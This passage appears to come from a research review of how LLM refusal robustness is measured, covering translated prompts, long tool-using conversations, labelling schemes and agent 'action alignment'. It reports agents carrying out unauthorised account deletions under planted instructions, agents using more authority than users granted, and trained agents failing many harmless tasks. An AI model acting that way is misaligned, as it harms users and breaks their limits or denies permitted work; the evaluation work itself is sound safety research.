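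Like safe completions, NEST responses depend on the request, but they also leave more room for harmful detail. On the Llama outputs, NEST had the lowest share of responses with moderately specific harmful content, at 20.8%, compared with 23.5% for stock refusals. At a stricter threshold for detail, NEST's share was higher than that of stock refusals, at 5.2% compared with 4.0%. That difference is only about six responses in 520, but it shows why a tester should look at severity as well as the overall rate.

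### Other languages and longer conversations

None of this work compares refusals with safe completions when the language, the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions) or the length of the conversation changes, and there appears to be no published study that does so directly. None of the related studies uses a divergence budget.

*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest work on language. Zhou and colleagues translated one of two parts of each harmful prompt and measured how much the refusal rate depended on which part they translated. On Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek, three of the four differences were about 5.3 percentage points and the fourth was −0.5, and none remained significant after correction for multiple tests. An exploratory test on Mistral Small 4 found a difference of 13.7 points in Spanish. They report unsafe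 compliance separately because fewer refusals don't necessarily mean more harm.

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compares single-turn refusals with refusals in longer tasks where models use tools. Llama-3.1-8B refused substantially more often in the longer tasks, but the two tests also used different prompt formats and tools, so the number of turns may not be the cause. The best evidence on system prompts is still the experiment by Latif and colleagues, in which a safety gain seen with a guardrail did not appear in plain chat.

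Papers label responses differently, which would make a direct comparison difficult even with the right data. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) counts a response as a refusal if it seems helpful but withholds the core information, which would include many safe completions. *MUSE* (2026) uses five labels, with separate ones for indirect refusal and partial compliance, and reports two attack success rates, one for full compliance alone and one that also includes partial compliance. A model that switches from flat refusals to safe completions could look unchanged under the first scheme and less safe under the second.

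### When the model acts instead of answering

Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that refusal is the wrong measure for agents, which are models that use tools to act on a user's behalf. A judge can identify harmful text from the output alone, because the text is harmful whoever asked for it. But whether deleting an account is harmful depends on what the user authorised and where the instruction came from, and neither appears in the command.

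One proposal is to judge an action by competence (whether it did what the user wanted), restraint (whether it stayed within the authority the user granted) and resistance (whether it ignored instructions planted by an attacker). A score based only on refusing and complying doesn't measure restraint. An agent that needs one folder but opens the whole account still gets full marks for complying with a harmless request.

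*Divergence-Bounded Perturbation as a Test of Refusal Robustness* takes its figures from earlier studies. In one, a model trained to resist planted instructions carried out unauthorised account deletions in 78% of attacks that avoided the usual warning words. In the paper's example, the model without this training refused. Models with the training also failed at the first step of 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the base model. In another study, models without such training used only the minimum necessary authority throughout on fewer than 15% of requests.

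These results are good evidence that a refusal score can be misleading. Li and Zhao go further and claim that training can't teach restraint, because the necessary information is missing from the model's input. That is too strong as a general rule, since a user or developer can state the limits in the prompt, though a model may still ignore them. Their remedy, a separate program that checks each action against the user's permissions, doesn't depend on this claim. Refusal still matters when someone openly asks an agent to help with a crime.

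A divergence test can define harm as exceeding the user's authority at any point in a sequence of actions, if the judge sees the permissions as well as the actions. The worst-case formula requires only a yes-or-no label. If an agent exceeds its user's authority in 2% of runs, a budget of 0.1 nats for the whole run allows at most 10.9%, the same as for a chatbot that gives harmful answers 2% of the time. But P must then include the tools' replies, and the budget covers only the model's choices if those replies follow the same probabilities as before. An attacker who plants instructions in a web page breaks this condition by changing the replies.
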